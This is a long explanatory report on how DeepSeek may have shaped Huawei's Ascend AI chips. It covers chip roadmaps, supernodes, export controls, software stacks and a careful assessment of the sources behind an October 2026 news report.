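# DeepSeek's role in the design of Huawei's Ascend AI chips

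## What are Ascend chips, and why does DeepSeek need them?

Ascend is a line of chips for artificial intelligence. Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones, launched the first of them in 2018. DeepSeek is an AI lab in Hangzhou, founded in 2023 by Liang Wenfeng with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. It publishes the parameters of its language models for anyone to download, and it became famous outside China in January 2025 with its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In October 2026 the American news site The Information reported that Huawei engineers had worked for an extended period at DeepSeek's offices and had incorporated the lab's requests into the design of future Ascend chips.

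DeepSeek makes models and sells no chips. Huawei makes both, but its managers now treat its models as secondary. According to 腾讯科技's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026), an analysis by Tencent's technology news desk, the chair of Huawei's supervisory board, Guo Ping, told new staff in September 2026 that in computing the company aimed to "become Nvidia", the American firm that dominates the market for AI chips. Guo conceded that Huawei had not taken the lead in large models despite starting early, and said its priority was to make other people's models run well on its hardware.

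### What the chips do

Ascend chips, like Nvidia's GPUs, are accelerators, which are chips designed for the large matrix multiplications that AI models consist of. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in tables. To process text, a computer turns each token (a word or part of one) into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one table after another. Each multiplication is made up of many small calculations that don't depend on one another, so an accelerator can do thousands of them at once on separate arithmetic units, while an ordinary processor does only a few at a time. Makers rate their accelerators by peak speed, usually in PFLOPS, or thousands of trillions of operations per second.

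A chip can reach its peak speed only if data reaches its arithmetic units fast enough. That data comes from high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory placed right beside the accelerator. The memory's capacity limits how much of a model one chip can hold, and its bandwidth limits how fast the data arrives. How much each of these matters depends on the task.

Training sets a model's parameters from data. The computer predicts the next token in a text, measures the error, calculates a correction to each parameter that would reduce it, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Thousands of chips share the work and must combine their corrections at every step, so a slow link or a broken chip can delay them all. The chips must also hold the corrections and intermediate results in memory, along with the parameters.

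Inference, which means running the finished model to answer users, has two stages. In the first, prefill, the model reads the user's prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available at the start, so the chip can fetch a parameter once and use it on thousands of them, and the speed of prefill is limited by arithmetic. In the second, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the parameters again for each new token. If a model uses 37 billion one-byte parameters per token, and the chip has 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and a peak of 1 PFLOPS, fetching the parameters takes about nine milliseconds and the arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. Serving many users together spreads each fetch over more tokens, but decode still depends much more on memory bandwidth than prefill does.

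Huawei has built its product line around this difference. Eric Xu, then the company's rotating chairman, presented a three-year chip roadmap at its annual conference in September 2025. It included two chips that use the same processor silicon with different memory (Xu, 2025, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*). The Ascend 950PR, with cheaper memory, is for prefill and for recommendation systems such as those in online shops. The Ascend 950DT, with faster memory, is for decode and training, which Xu grouped together because both need high bandwidth to memory and between chips.

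### Why the links matter as much as the chips

DeepSeek's main models are mixtures of experts, in which many layers consist of sub-networks called experts. A small component called a router picks a few experts for each token. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. In a typical layer, the router picks eight of 256 experts.

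This greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the storage, because the next token may need any of the experts, so all of them have to stay in fast memory. At one byte per parameter, V3 would fill the memory of nearly five 950DTs before storing any user's conversation. Operators therefore spread the experts over many chips. At each layer of experts, a token's numbers travel to the chips that hold its eight experts, and the results travel back before the next layer can begin. If the links between chips are slow, even fast arithmetic units sit idle.

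Huawei said in its September 2026 keynote that communication takes up more than 40% of training time in large clusters of conventional servers, according to *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026), a detailed account of the speech for the Chinese site DoNews. Huawei gave no separate figure for mixtures of experts.

Huawei's answer is the supernode, called a SuperPoD in its English material, which links many accelerators so closely that software can treat them as one computer. 杨 reported a definition in which the chips in a supernode share a single system of memory addresses across separate machines. The first supernode, on sale since March 2025, joins up to 384 Ascend 910C chips. Xu's roadmap included a successor with up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips, filling 160 cabinets.

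Supernodes help, but it is less clear by how much. 杨 cited a Huawei simulation of 100,000 chips in which supernodes of about 4,000 raised utilisation, the share of peak speed that a training run achieves, by a factor of 2.75 over servers of eight chips. At the same conference, the head of Huawei's network and computing business said that its interconnect raises the utilisation of a 100,000-chip cluster from 20% to 35%, according to 李 (2026), in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*. That is a factor of 1.75, though the two claims may rest on different baselines. Both figures come from Huawei, the seller, and neither was measured in a customer's training run.

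Huawei also builds supernodes because its individual chips are weak. Xu said in 2025 that Huawei lacks access to advanced manufacturing processes and had therefore focused on combining chips. TahawulTech quoted him conceding that one Huawei chip does not perform as well as one of Nvidia's. He claimed that the 8,192-chip supernode would have 56.8 times as many processors as Nvidia's planned NVL144 system and 6.7 times the computing power. Those figures imply that each Ascend 950DT has roughly an eighth of the computing power of an Nvidia processor.

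### The roadmap

Wang Tao (David Wang in English), Xu's successor as rotating chairman, revised the plan on 17 September 2026 in a speech that Huawei lists as "Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation". The table below shows both versions. Rates and dates come from Xu's speech and from 杨's and 李's reports of Wang's speech. Memory sizes for the 950PR and the 970 come from *Huawei Connect 2025*, by the research firm Forrester. FP8 is a compact eight-bit number format now common in AI work.

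| Chip | Purpose | Date | Peak FP8 rate | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | Training and inference | In supernodes since March 2025 | No FP8 support; about 0.8 PFLOPS in a format Xu did not name | Not given in either speech |
| 950PR | Prefill, recommendation | First quarter of 2026 | 1 PFLOPS | 128 GB |
| 950DT | Decode, training | Fourth quarter of 2026 | 1 PFLOPS | 144 GB |
| 960DT | Decode, training | First quarter of 2027 (was fourth quarter) | 2 PFLOPS | Up to 288 GB |
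| 960PR | Prefill, recommendation | Third quarter of 2027 (was fourth quarter) | Not announced; 8 PFLOPS in the four-bit format FP4 | Not announced |
| 970 | Training and inference | 2028 | 4 PFLOPS | 288 GB in the 2025 plan |
| 980 | Not announced | 2029 | Not announced; Huawei promises a further doubling | Not announced |

These figures are design targets and peak rates. The suffixes of the two 960 chips, which Huawei carried over from the 950 pair, indicate their purposes.

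Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026) gave the revised launch dates as the first quarter of 2027 for the 960DT and the third quarter for the 960PR. Wang said the schedule changed because development was running ahead of expectations. However, 董 (2026) pointed out in *华为全联接大会* that the 2025 roadmap gave a single date for the whole 960 series and did not divide it into two chips. The "three quarters early" figure therefore applies to only one of the two chips in the series.

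According to 杨, Wang said the 960DT would be "ready" in the first quarter, but a lab that wants to train a large model needs whole supernodes, which come later. 李 reported that an air-cooled 960 supernode would go on sale in the second quarter of 2027 and a liquid-cooled one in the third, while 董 put each a quarter later. Xu had promised a 960 supernode for the fourth quarter of 2027, so buyers of complete systems gain one or two quarters.

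The planned supernode has also become smaller. Xu's version was to hold up to 15,488 chips and reach 30 EFLOPS in FP8 (an EFLOPS is a thousand PFLOPS). Wang's holds 4,096 and reaches 8 EFLOPS, as TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) also reported. Buyers can still join many supernodes into a larger cluster, but links between supernodes are generally slower than those inside one. The chip itself still matches Huawei's 2025 roadmap, with 2 PFLOPS in FP8 and 288 GB of memory by 李's figures for the 960DT. 李 also reported that its memory bandwidth will be 9.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT, which will help most in decode.

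Wang said customers had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes of the 910C and that the 950 supernode had entered commercial use at scale. 董 attributed the 1,000 figure to the 950, but 杨, 李 and TechNode all attributed it to the older 910C, which is much more plausible because the 950 is so new. The 950 machine that Huawei showed publicly in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, an eighth of the number in the full design.

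### Export rules and CUDA

Ascend chips matter to DeepSeek largely because Chinese companies cannot freely buy the most powerful accelerators. Since October 2022 the US government has required a licence to export these to China, and it has revised the limits several times. Forrester says the controls block access to Nvidia's high-end GPUs and to the Dutch company ASML's most advanced chip-making machines, which is why Huawei's own chips lag. Nvidia still shipped about 2.2 million of the 4 million accelerator cards sold in China in 2025, or 55%, according to figures from the market researcher IDC cited by 腾讯科技.

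Pressure also comes from China. TahawulTech reported that a Chinese regulator ordered the country's technology companies in September 2025 to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips. Pressure from both governments gives DeepSeek good reason to want a domestic supplier, and Huawei is the largest. Huawei shipped about 812,000 cards in 2025, according to IDC, roughly half of all those sold by Chinese makers and three times as many as second-place T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit.

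Changing chip supplier also means changing software, and developers relied on Nvidia's software before there were any export rules. An accelerator runs kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Programmers write kernels for Nvidia's chips on a platform called CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2007, and over nearly two decades they have built up a huge stock of fast, well-tested kernels. Many researchers never see these kernels because they write in a framework such as PyTorch, which calls the kernels for them. A framework can in principle call Huawei's kernels instead, but a kernel hand-tuned for an Nvidia GPU will not run on an Ascend chip. An engineer has to rewrite it for hardware with different arithmetic units and a different memory layout, and then find out why it is slow. DeepSeek writes many of its own kernels, so switching takes it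 more work than it would take a lab that uses standard ones.

Huawei's counterpart to CUDA is called CANN. Xu said in 2025 that customers had raised many issues with Ascend after DeepSeek released its models openly, and that Huawei had responded by deciding to publish most of CANN's source code by the end of that year. In a 2026 press release for a trade fair in Barcelona, Huawei described CANN as fully open-source and said it works with outside projects including PyTorch and TileLang, a language for writing kernels that can run on different makers' chips. By September, 杨 reported, outsiders made up 61% of CANN's developers, more than 5,200 people were active in its community each month, and developers had trained over 40 models on Ascend from the start. These are Huawei's own figures, and they don't show how many of those models were close to DeepSeek's in size.

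## What did The Information report, and how well is it supported?

The Information published *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips in a Growing Challenge* on 19 October 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter. Most of the article is behind a paywall, but the free opening includes the central claim that DeepSeek is working closely with Huawei "to shape the design of future AI chips". It also describes the relationship as going beyond the usual conversations between such companies.

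The more specific claims come from outlets that retold the article. The financial news site EconoTimes published the fullest retelling, *DeepSeek Partners With Huawei to Challenge Nvidia in AI Chips*, the same day. Hess (2026) covered the story a day later in *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia* for DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology trade publication.

| Claim | In The Information's free opening? | In the retellings |
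|---|---|---|
| The sources are two people familiar with the matter | Yes | EconoTimes does not mention them |
| The relationship is closer than usual for a customer and supplier | Yes | Hess |
| DeepSeek influences the design of future chips | Yes | Hess and EconoTimes |
| Huawei engineers have been working at DeepSeek's offices | No | EconoTimes |
| The work covers computation, data transfer between processors and training efficiency | No | EconoTimes |
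| DeepSeek intends to start training on the Ascend 950DT by the end of 2026 | No | EconoTimes |
| Most 960DT chips will go to DeepSeek, with deliveries in the first quarter of 2027 | No | EconoTimes |

EconoTimes names The Information as its source for the claims about the engineers and their work. It describes the training plan only as "reportedly" and writes that Huawei "is also expected to allocate" most of the 960DT chips, without saying who expects this. Both claims probably come from The Information's article too, because it is tagged with the 950DT and the 960DT, but the tags don't show what the article says about either chip.

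An expected allocation is also weaker than a promise. Huawei may have signed a contract, or may only have told DeepSeek that it was first in the queue. "Most" could refer to all the 960DTs Huawei will make or only to the first batch. The first batch seems more likely, because Huawei plans to launch the chip in the same quarter as the expected deliveries.

### Missing details

Neither the free opening of The Information's article nor EconoTimes' account gives the number of engineers or the dates of their stay, and neither mentions a contract or a specific chip feature that Huawei changed. EconoTimes writes only that the engineers have been working at DeepSeek's offices, which could mean a few weeks or most of a year.

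The phrase "future AI chips" could include both the 960DT, due early in 2027, and the 970, planned for 2028. The date of a request determines which of them DeepSeek could have influenced. A factory needs a finished design months before the first chips ship, and Huawei then has to test the chips it gets back. A request from the summer of 2026 would almost certainly be too late for the 960DT, though it could still affect the 970. A request from 2024 or early 2025 could have reached the 960DT.

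The three areas of work, computation, data transfer and training efficiency, are also very broad. The first two make up most of what an accelerator does, and the third depends on both. Any large customer would ask for improvements in them. If the report named a number format or a change to the links between chips, engineers could look for it in the hardware Huawei ships.

EconoTimes includes no comment from either company. In April, Reuters' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026) summarized an earlier report by The Information and noted that neither company had immediately responded.

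### What could two unnamed people know?

Someone "familiar with the matter" could be an engineer who sat in the meetings or an investor who heard about them afterwards. Readers can't tell which, although The Information's reporters know. Two people also provide independent support only if they learned of the matter separately.

In September 2026, The Information reported in *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, citing two people, that Liang had told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority and that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter. Nothing public shows that the October sources were investors, but if they were, their claims about training and supply might only repeat what Liang had told them.

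A source's knowledge also depends on where they work. Someone at DeepSeek could easily see Huawei engineers in the office and learn what the lab had asked them for, but might not know whether Huawei's designers then changed anything. Someone on Huawei's design team would know about a change, but other customers may have asked for it too. Two people can therefore establish that the engineers were there more easily than they can establish that DeepSeek influenced a chip. The claims about training and supply concern plans, which the companies can later change even if a source reported them accurately.

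The Information has cited more sources for other stories about DeepSeek. In December 2025, it cited six people for its report that the lab was developing its next major model on several thousand smuggled Nvidia chips. Liu's April 2026 report, *DeepSeek's New AI Model Will Be a Victory for Huawei*, cited five people with direct knowledge for its account of bulk orders for Huawei's new chip, according to Reuters. Liu and Osawa cited three people for an earlier report that DeepSeek would train some of its smaller models on Huawei chips.

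Huawei later confirmed important parts of The Information's reporting. Liu had reported that DeepSeek's V4 model would run on Huawei's latest chips. After V4's release that month, Huawei said in a livestream that its entire supernode line was "fully adapted" to running the model, according to the South China Morning Post. Huawei also said that its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, a lighter version, according to the Israeli news site CTech. That fits Liu and Osawa's earlier reporting on smaller models.

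This record makes it less likely that the October report is badly wrong. However, Huawei had a commercial reason to announce that V4 ran on its chips, and customers could test the claim. Huawei may never explain why it changed a circuit inside a chip, or who asked for the change.

### Support or design?

Huawei engineers at DeepSeek's offices could have been helping DeepSeek get its software to run on existing chips (support engineering) or collecting requests from DeepSeek that would change a future chip (design input).

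There is much more public evidence of support engineering. Chipmakers routinely examine new models before release to tune their software. With V4, DeepSeek gave early access to Huawei but not to the American firms, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*. Reuters also reported in April that DeepSeek had spent months working directly with Huawei and another Chinese chip designer to rewrite parts of V4's code. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek itself announced that it had developed programming tools for Ascend with Huawei, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026).

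Huawei had also sent engineers to DeepSeek before. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that they were there to help train a model called R2 on existing Ascend chips. By itself, the presence of a Huawei team in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek had input into chip design.

Still, support work can lead to design input. Suppose an engineer finds that the arithmetic units in an Ascend chip sit idle while they wait for results from experts on other chips. Better code may hide some of the delay, but the hardware may cause the rest. The engineer can report this to Huawei's chip designers, who then decide whether to change the next chip, weighing a faster link against its cost, the space it takes up and what other customers want. A person at DeepSeek could honestly say this process shaped the design, even if Huawei adopted few of the lab's requests.

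Huawei has good reason to listen to DeepSeek. Two days after The Information's report, Shan and Patel (2026) argued in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that Huawei has no frontier lab of its own to prove what its chips can do, while DeepSeek cannot buy the computing power it needs. Their introduction describes a trade in which Huawei provides hardware and its basic software, and DeepSeek provides workloads and engineering. It doesn't mention requests for future chips, but this counts only slightly against The Information's claim, because Shan and Patel were examining the 950PR, a chip that already exists.

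Two other accounts describe DeepSeek making technical demands of chipmakers. DoNews' *DeepSeek横空出世前夜，梁文锋密会华为昇腾* (2026) retells a scene from a book about Ascend by the internet researcher 方兴东, in which Liang met Huawei engineers at a Guangzhou hotel in December 2024 and asked for 100 PFLOPS from the first Ascend supernode. By Huawei's figures for the 910C, the full 384-chip machine peaks at roughly 300 PFLOPS, so Liang was probably asking for 100 PFLOPS in real use. Huawei could pursue that through software and tuning without changing the chip.

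The other account comes from Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, who said on a podcast that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had visited DeepSeek to ask its engineers technical questions. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026), Lee said that DeepSeek had suggested design changes to deal with a data-transfer bottleneck in Nvidia's chips. Lee gave no date, and 凤凰网 guessed that the visit took place around 2024. The story is second-hand, but it makes it more plausible that DeepSeek's engineers can give a chip designer useful advice. It also suggests that DeepSeek does not give such advice only to Huawei. If its relationship with Huawei is unusually close, the difference must lie in how often the two companies talk, how much Huawei reveals about its plans, or how many of DeepSeek's requests Huawei adopts.

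### From "shaping" to "designing"

The claim grew stronger as other outlets retold it. The Information wrote that DeepSeek was working to "shape the design" of future chips. Hess used a similar phrase, "influence the design", but DIGITIMES called the arrangement "chip co-design" in its headline. EconoTimes wrote that DeepSeek is collaborating with Huawei "to develop advanced AI chips optimized for its models".

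These phrases describe different amounts of involvement. A customer can influence a chip by persuading its maker to enlarge one memory buffer, even if the maker's engineers do all the design work. Co-design means designing a chip together with the models that run on it, and changing each to suit the other. Joint development suggests that DeepSeek's staff do some of the chip design, which goes well beyond the claim in The Information's opening.

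"Co-design" had already been used to describe DeepSeek fitting its V4 model to Huawei's chips. In mid-2026, *The Co-Design*, a China AI Dispatch newsletter, quoted SemiAnalysis as describing V4 as "in part co-designed for Huawei Ascend inference". DeepSeek could have done this without any influence over the hardware, because Huawei had published the main specifications of the 950 chips in September 2025, seven months before V4 came out. The October report is about Huawei fitting its chips to DeepSeek's models, so evidence about V4's design does little to support it.

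CTech reported in July 2026 that DeepSeek was developing its own chip for inference. A statement that DeepSeek is "designing AI chips" could therefore be true of that project but misleading about Ascend.

### Other reporting on the training plan

Reports differ on when DeepSeek plans to train on Ascend chips. In early September, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek would install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a new data centre for inference and had no current plans to train on them. The Information's September and October reports both pointed to training on Huawei chips, with the first deliveries or the first runs before the end of the year.

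In November the Chinese outlet STAR Market Daily, citing multiple industry sources, reported that DeepSeek would train its next main model, V5, on Ascend chips. TechNode relayed the story in *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, Li (2026) identified the chips as the 950 series and wrote that full training would take place in 2027.

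These accounts are compatible if DeepSeek changed its plans after September, or if it starts with small runs in 2026 and trains V5 in 2027. The November reports support the claim that DeepSeek wants to train on Ascend, but they suggest that the end of 2026 is early for a major model. They provide no evidence on whether DeepSeek has influenced the design of any chip.

The same is true of what DeepSeek and a person close to it said in early December. On 1 December the lab published the inference code it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips. A person close to DeepSeek told 凤凰网 that working closely with Ascend and other domestic chipmakers was one of the lab's priorities for the year.

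## How did Huawei and DeepSeek come to work so closely?

In 2025 Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but DeepSeek never completed a successful training run. The Financial Times first reported this in August, and Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek reportedly urged by Chinese authorities to train new model on Huawei* retold the story in more detail than most. Three people told the Financial Times that after the success of R1 in January, Chinese authorities encouraged DeepSeek to train on Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's. After the failed attempt with R2, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference.

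These problems were the main reason DeepSeek missed a launch planned for May, according to a summary of the article on SemiWiki, a chip industry website. Neither retelling names the Ascend chip DeepSeek used, but it was almost certainly one of the 910 series, since the 950 was not yet on sale. On this account, DeepSeek tried Ascend at least partly because officials wanted it to.

### What can stop a long training run

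The Financial Times named three faults: the chips were unstable, the links between them were slow, and Huawei's software was worse than Nvidia's.

Instability can stop a training run completely, because the chips wait for one another at every step. If each chip breaks down once in five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 chips has a breakdown about every four and a half hours. Operators regularly save the model's state as a checkpoint, so after a breakdown they can replace the chip, load the last checkpoint and repeat only the work done since then. With hourly checkpoints, this delay is tolerable. But if the chips break down ten times as often, the cluster stops about every 26 minutes, usually before the next checkpoint, and the run barely advances. Saving more often helps, but each save also takes time.

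A chip can also return a wrong number without stopping, and the error then spreads into the corrections that other chips apply. Engineers would like to find the bad chip by repeating a step and comparing the results. But computers round sums, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, so if the order varies, two repeats can differ even when every chip is healthy. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes kernels that keep the order fixed and lists easier debugging of hardware and software as one benefit.

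Slow links are more likely to prolong a run than to stop it, but a run that takes twice as long also has twice as many breakdowns. DeepSeek has published no measurements from the R2 runs. The best available substitutes are in *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute published in July. The institute's engineers trained V4-Pro, a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on a supernode of Ascend 910C chips and found that communication took 52.2% of the chips' time.

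Traffic between experts made up only 14.5% of that communication, a low share that the engineers credited to the supernode's fast links. Nearly half came from combining results and parameters that they had to spread across several chips, partly because each processor had only 64 GB of memory. Some of the time that a chip loses to communication may therefore come from a shortage of memory.

Weak software causes more trouble in training than in inference. A chip running a finished model needs kernels that carry out each operation in the forward direction. Training also needs kernels that work backwards from the error to calculate the correction for each parameter. DeepSeek invents some of its own operations, so somebody has to write forward and backward kernels for them on Ascend. A subtle mistake in a backward kernel can damage the model without stopping the training run.

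A correct kernel can still be very slow. V4 uses sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones. The institute's engineers found that its backward kernel took 16.9% of all computing time, more than any other kernel, although the arithmetic units were busy for less than a tenth of that time. With the publicly available training recipe, the chips reached 11.67% utilisation. The engineers raised this to 34.22% by dividing the work differently and rewriting slow kernels, partly with an AI agent. That improvement would shorten a training run of almost six months to two.

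### From R2 to V4

After the R2 failure, most of the public work on running DeepSeek's models on Ascend concerned inference. Where it involved training, the distinction between pre-training and post-training matters. Pre-training gives a model its general abilities from trillions of tokens of text. Post-training then adapts the model to follow instructions and perform particular tasks, using far less data.

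| Date | Model | Who did the work | Ascend chip | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between January and August 2025 | R2 | DeepSeek, with a visiting Huawei team | Not named | Training, stage not given; no successful run |
| September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | Huawei's Ascend and CANN teams, with outside developers | Not named | Inference |
| April 2026 | V4-Pro and V4-Flash | Huawei and DeepSeek | 950PR, 950DT and older chips | Inference |
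| By April 2026 | V4-Flash | Not stated | Not stated | Part of training, stage not given |
| June 2026 | V4-Pro | Huawei and three Shenzhen research institutions | At least 1,000 910Cs | Post-training |

DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, an experimental model with sparse attention, on 29 September 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek’s new AI model debuts with support for China-native chips and CANN*, it could run on Ascend from the first day. Huawei's Ascend team and outside developers adapted vLLM, a widely used open-source inference program, and the CANN team published instructions for running the model. Two other Chinese chipmakers, Cambricon and Hygon, also announced support for the model on their chips. All three chipmakers probably had some advance notice, so this is weak evidence of a special relationship with Huawei.

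The work on V4 went further, with DeepSeek giving Huawei several weeks with the model before its release on 24 April 2026. Chow and Chen reported in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that Huawei credited close work with DeepSeek before the launch for its ability to support V4 inference on both the 950PR and the 950DT. The 950DT was not due on sale until late in the year, so Huawei must have used early samples or a simulation of the chip.

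DeepSeek's own engineers also worked on Ascend this time. Their V4 report describes a way of handling experts in small groups, so a chip can calculate with one group while the data for the next is still arriving. They tested it on both Nvidia and Ascend chips and reported that general inference ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as with strong alternatives that did not merge these steps. They didn't give separate results for each chip, and at that point they published the code only for Nvidia's.

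Inference on V4 did not require the new chips. vLLM's guide for Ascend users, *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*, lists one server with eight older Ascend chips as enough to run a compressed version of V4-Flash.

Both companies had commercial reasons to keep working together. The Information reported that before the launch, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's new chips to offer V4 to their own customers, and that the price of the 950PR rose by 20%. DeepSeek was short of computing power. Reuters reported that V4-Pro therefore cost up to 12 times as much to use as V4-Flash, and that DeepSeek expected the price to fall sharply once Huawei's 950 supernodes were running at scale.

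### Did Ascend chips train V4-Flash?

Huawei said on launch day that V4-Flash was partly trained on its chips, but reports of the statement don't specify which part of the training. DeepSeek had trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia chips, and Baptista noted that the company did not say whether it had also used them to train V4. Before the launch, an unnamed senior Trump administration official had said that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia's most advanced chips.

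These claims can both be true. DeepSeek's post-training of V4 included reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers, a reward system scores them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers is inference, which Ascend chips already did well enough for DeepSeek to use them. Huawei's statement would be accurate if Ascend chips had only written answers while Nvidia chips did all the parameter adjustment. It would also be accurate if Ascend chips had done some of the pre-training, which would be a much greater advance on R2.

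Some evidence suggests that V4-Pro was not trained on Ascend chips before the launch. At the end of April, the Chinese broker Soochow Securities wrote that Ascend chips had been used in training V4-Flash, but that V4-Pro was still being adapted for training on Chinese chips.

### The post-training of V4-Pro

In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a team had post-trained V4-Pro on a cluster of at least 1,000 Huawei chips. Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that the team came from Huawei and three research institutions in the city, including the Loop Area Institute. The team adjusted all the model's parameters, which is much more demanding than the common shortcut of training a small add-on.

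DeepSeek was not among the partners. The team didn't need its help, because anyone can download V4-Pro's parameters. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* noted that DeepSeek had not commented and that the announcement gave no benchmarks, running time or measure of efficiency.

The Loop Area Institute's July paper, which probably describes the same project, gave some of the missing figures. Besides the utilisation rates, the institute's engineers reported that training remained stable. They trained the model to solve problems in operations research, the mathematics of tasks such as scheduling and delivery routing, and the model's average score on four tests rose from 70.16% to 77.33%.

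This is good evidence that Ascend chips can perform the calculations that training requires, including the backward kernels, on one of DeepSeek's largest models. It is much weaker evidence that they could pre-train such a model. DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, using 49 billion parameters for each. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 10 trillion trillion operations. A thousand 910Cs at 34% utilisation would need more than a year to do this, so a lab would need many more chips and would face more frequent breakdowns. Neither the June announcement nor the July paper shows how well Ascend would work at that scale. In November, TechNode relayed a report that DeepSeek planned to train V5 on Ascend, which would test this.

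### Which episodes could have changed a chip?

Unlike support engineering, design input has to reach Huawei's designers before tape-out, when they send the finished design to the factory. A later request may still lead to a small correction, but a larger change has to wait for the next chip.

By this test, the R2 visit was support engineering. The chips already existed, and Huawei's team was trying to get a training run to work on them. The work on V3.2-Exp was also support, since Huawei's programmers were adapting their software to a model DeepSeek had already designed. The June post-training was support too, but for a public model, and DeepSeek is not known to have taken part.

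V4 is a less obvious case, because the companies prepared it for Huawei's 950 chips, which were only just reaching the market. Yet Huawei must have largely settled the 950's design by September 2025, when it published the main specifications. DeepSeek's early work with the 950 could have exposed faults for Huawei to correct, but the evidence shows only that the two companies adapted software to the chip.

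Only the stay reported in October 2026 concerned chip design. According to EconoTimes' secondhand account, the Huawei engineers were at DeepSeek's offices to improve chip designs to meet the lab's technical requirements. An earlier public hint of design input is UE8M0, a number format that DeepSeek linked in August 2025 to upcoming Chinese chips.

Huawei could still have learned from the support work what to change. Of the faults the Financial Times named, weak software can be fixed without a new chip, slow links may need new hardware, and instability could need a software fix or new hardware, depending on its cause. The Shenzhen measurements also suggest that chips with more memory would lose less time to communication. Huawei plans to double the memory in the 960DT, but it had already announced this in 2025, and any maker of AI chips would know that large models need more memory. A new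 chip that fixes one of DeepSeek's problems is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek asked for the fix.

DeepSeek can also make more precise requests than before. In July 2026, CTech's *DeepSeek moves beyond AI models with custom chip project* reported that the lab was quietly hiring chip engineers to develop its own inference chip. One source said the project had begun about a year earlier, which would be around the time of the R2 failure. Engineers with this background can tell Huawei which part of a chip is slowing a kernel down, and roughly what a change would cost. But the project could make DeepSeek a competitor, which gives Huawei a reason to be careful about what it reveals.

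### Was it one stay or two?

No public source establishes whether the Huawei engineers who came in 2025 stayed on or whether Huawei sent a new team later. Public accounts of the reported second visit give no starting date. For the first visit, SemiWiki's summary places the engineers at DeepSeek's office, while Tom's Hardware wrote that they went to its data centres.

The companies kept working together in between. According to SemiWiki, DeepSeek was still working with Huawei in August 2025 to make R2 run on Ascend for inference. Work on V3.2-Exp and V4 followed, then the joint programming tools of September 2026 and the inference code covered in TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). But they could have done much of this remotely, so it doesn't show that anyone from Huawei stayed in DeepSeek's offices throughout.

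A team would probably have had to be there since the first half of 2025 to pass on requests in time to change the 960DT.

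## What has DeepSeek asked chip designers for?

Nobody has published the private requests DeepSeek's engineers made to Huawei. But DeepSeek has published three lists of requests to chipmakers in general. The first came out in December 2024, so Huawei's designers could have read it more than two years before the planned launch of the 960DT.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) includes suggestions on chip design for "AI hardware vendors". Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), including Liang Wenfeng, extended them in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper for a computer architecture conference. *DeepSeek-V4* contains the most recent list, a short set of proposals.

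The two earlier lists came from training V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with export rules, and its links within a server run at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. Some of the requests therefore concern weaknesses of that one chip and may matter less on an Ascend. The V4 proposals have a broader basis because DeepSeek had by then tested its method of handling experts on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

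An H800 has 132 cores. Each contains a matrix unit, which does matrix multiplications very fast, and slower general-purpose units for everything else. Many of DeepSeek's requests concern jobs that the general-purpose units had to do because no other part of the chip could.

### Moving data between chips

During V3's training, DeepSeek reserved 20 of each chip's 132 cores for communication. At every layer of experts, these cores copied the numbers representing each token into the memory areas that the network cards read from, and forwarded arriving data to the right chip in the server. They also added up the results that came back from the experts. None of this work used the matrix units, so about 15% of them went unused on each chip.

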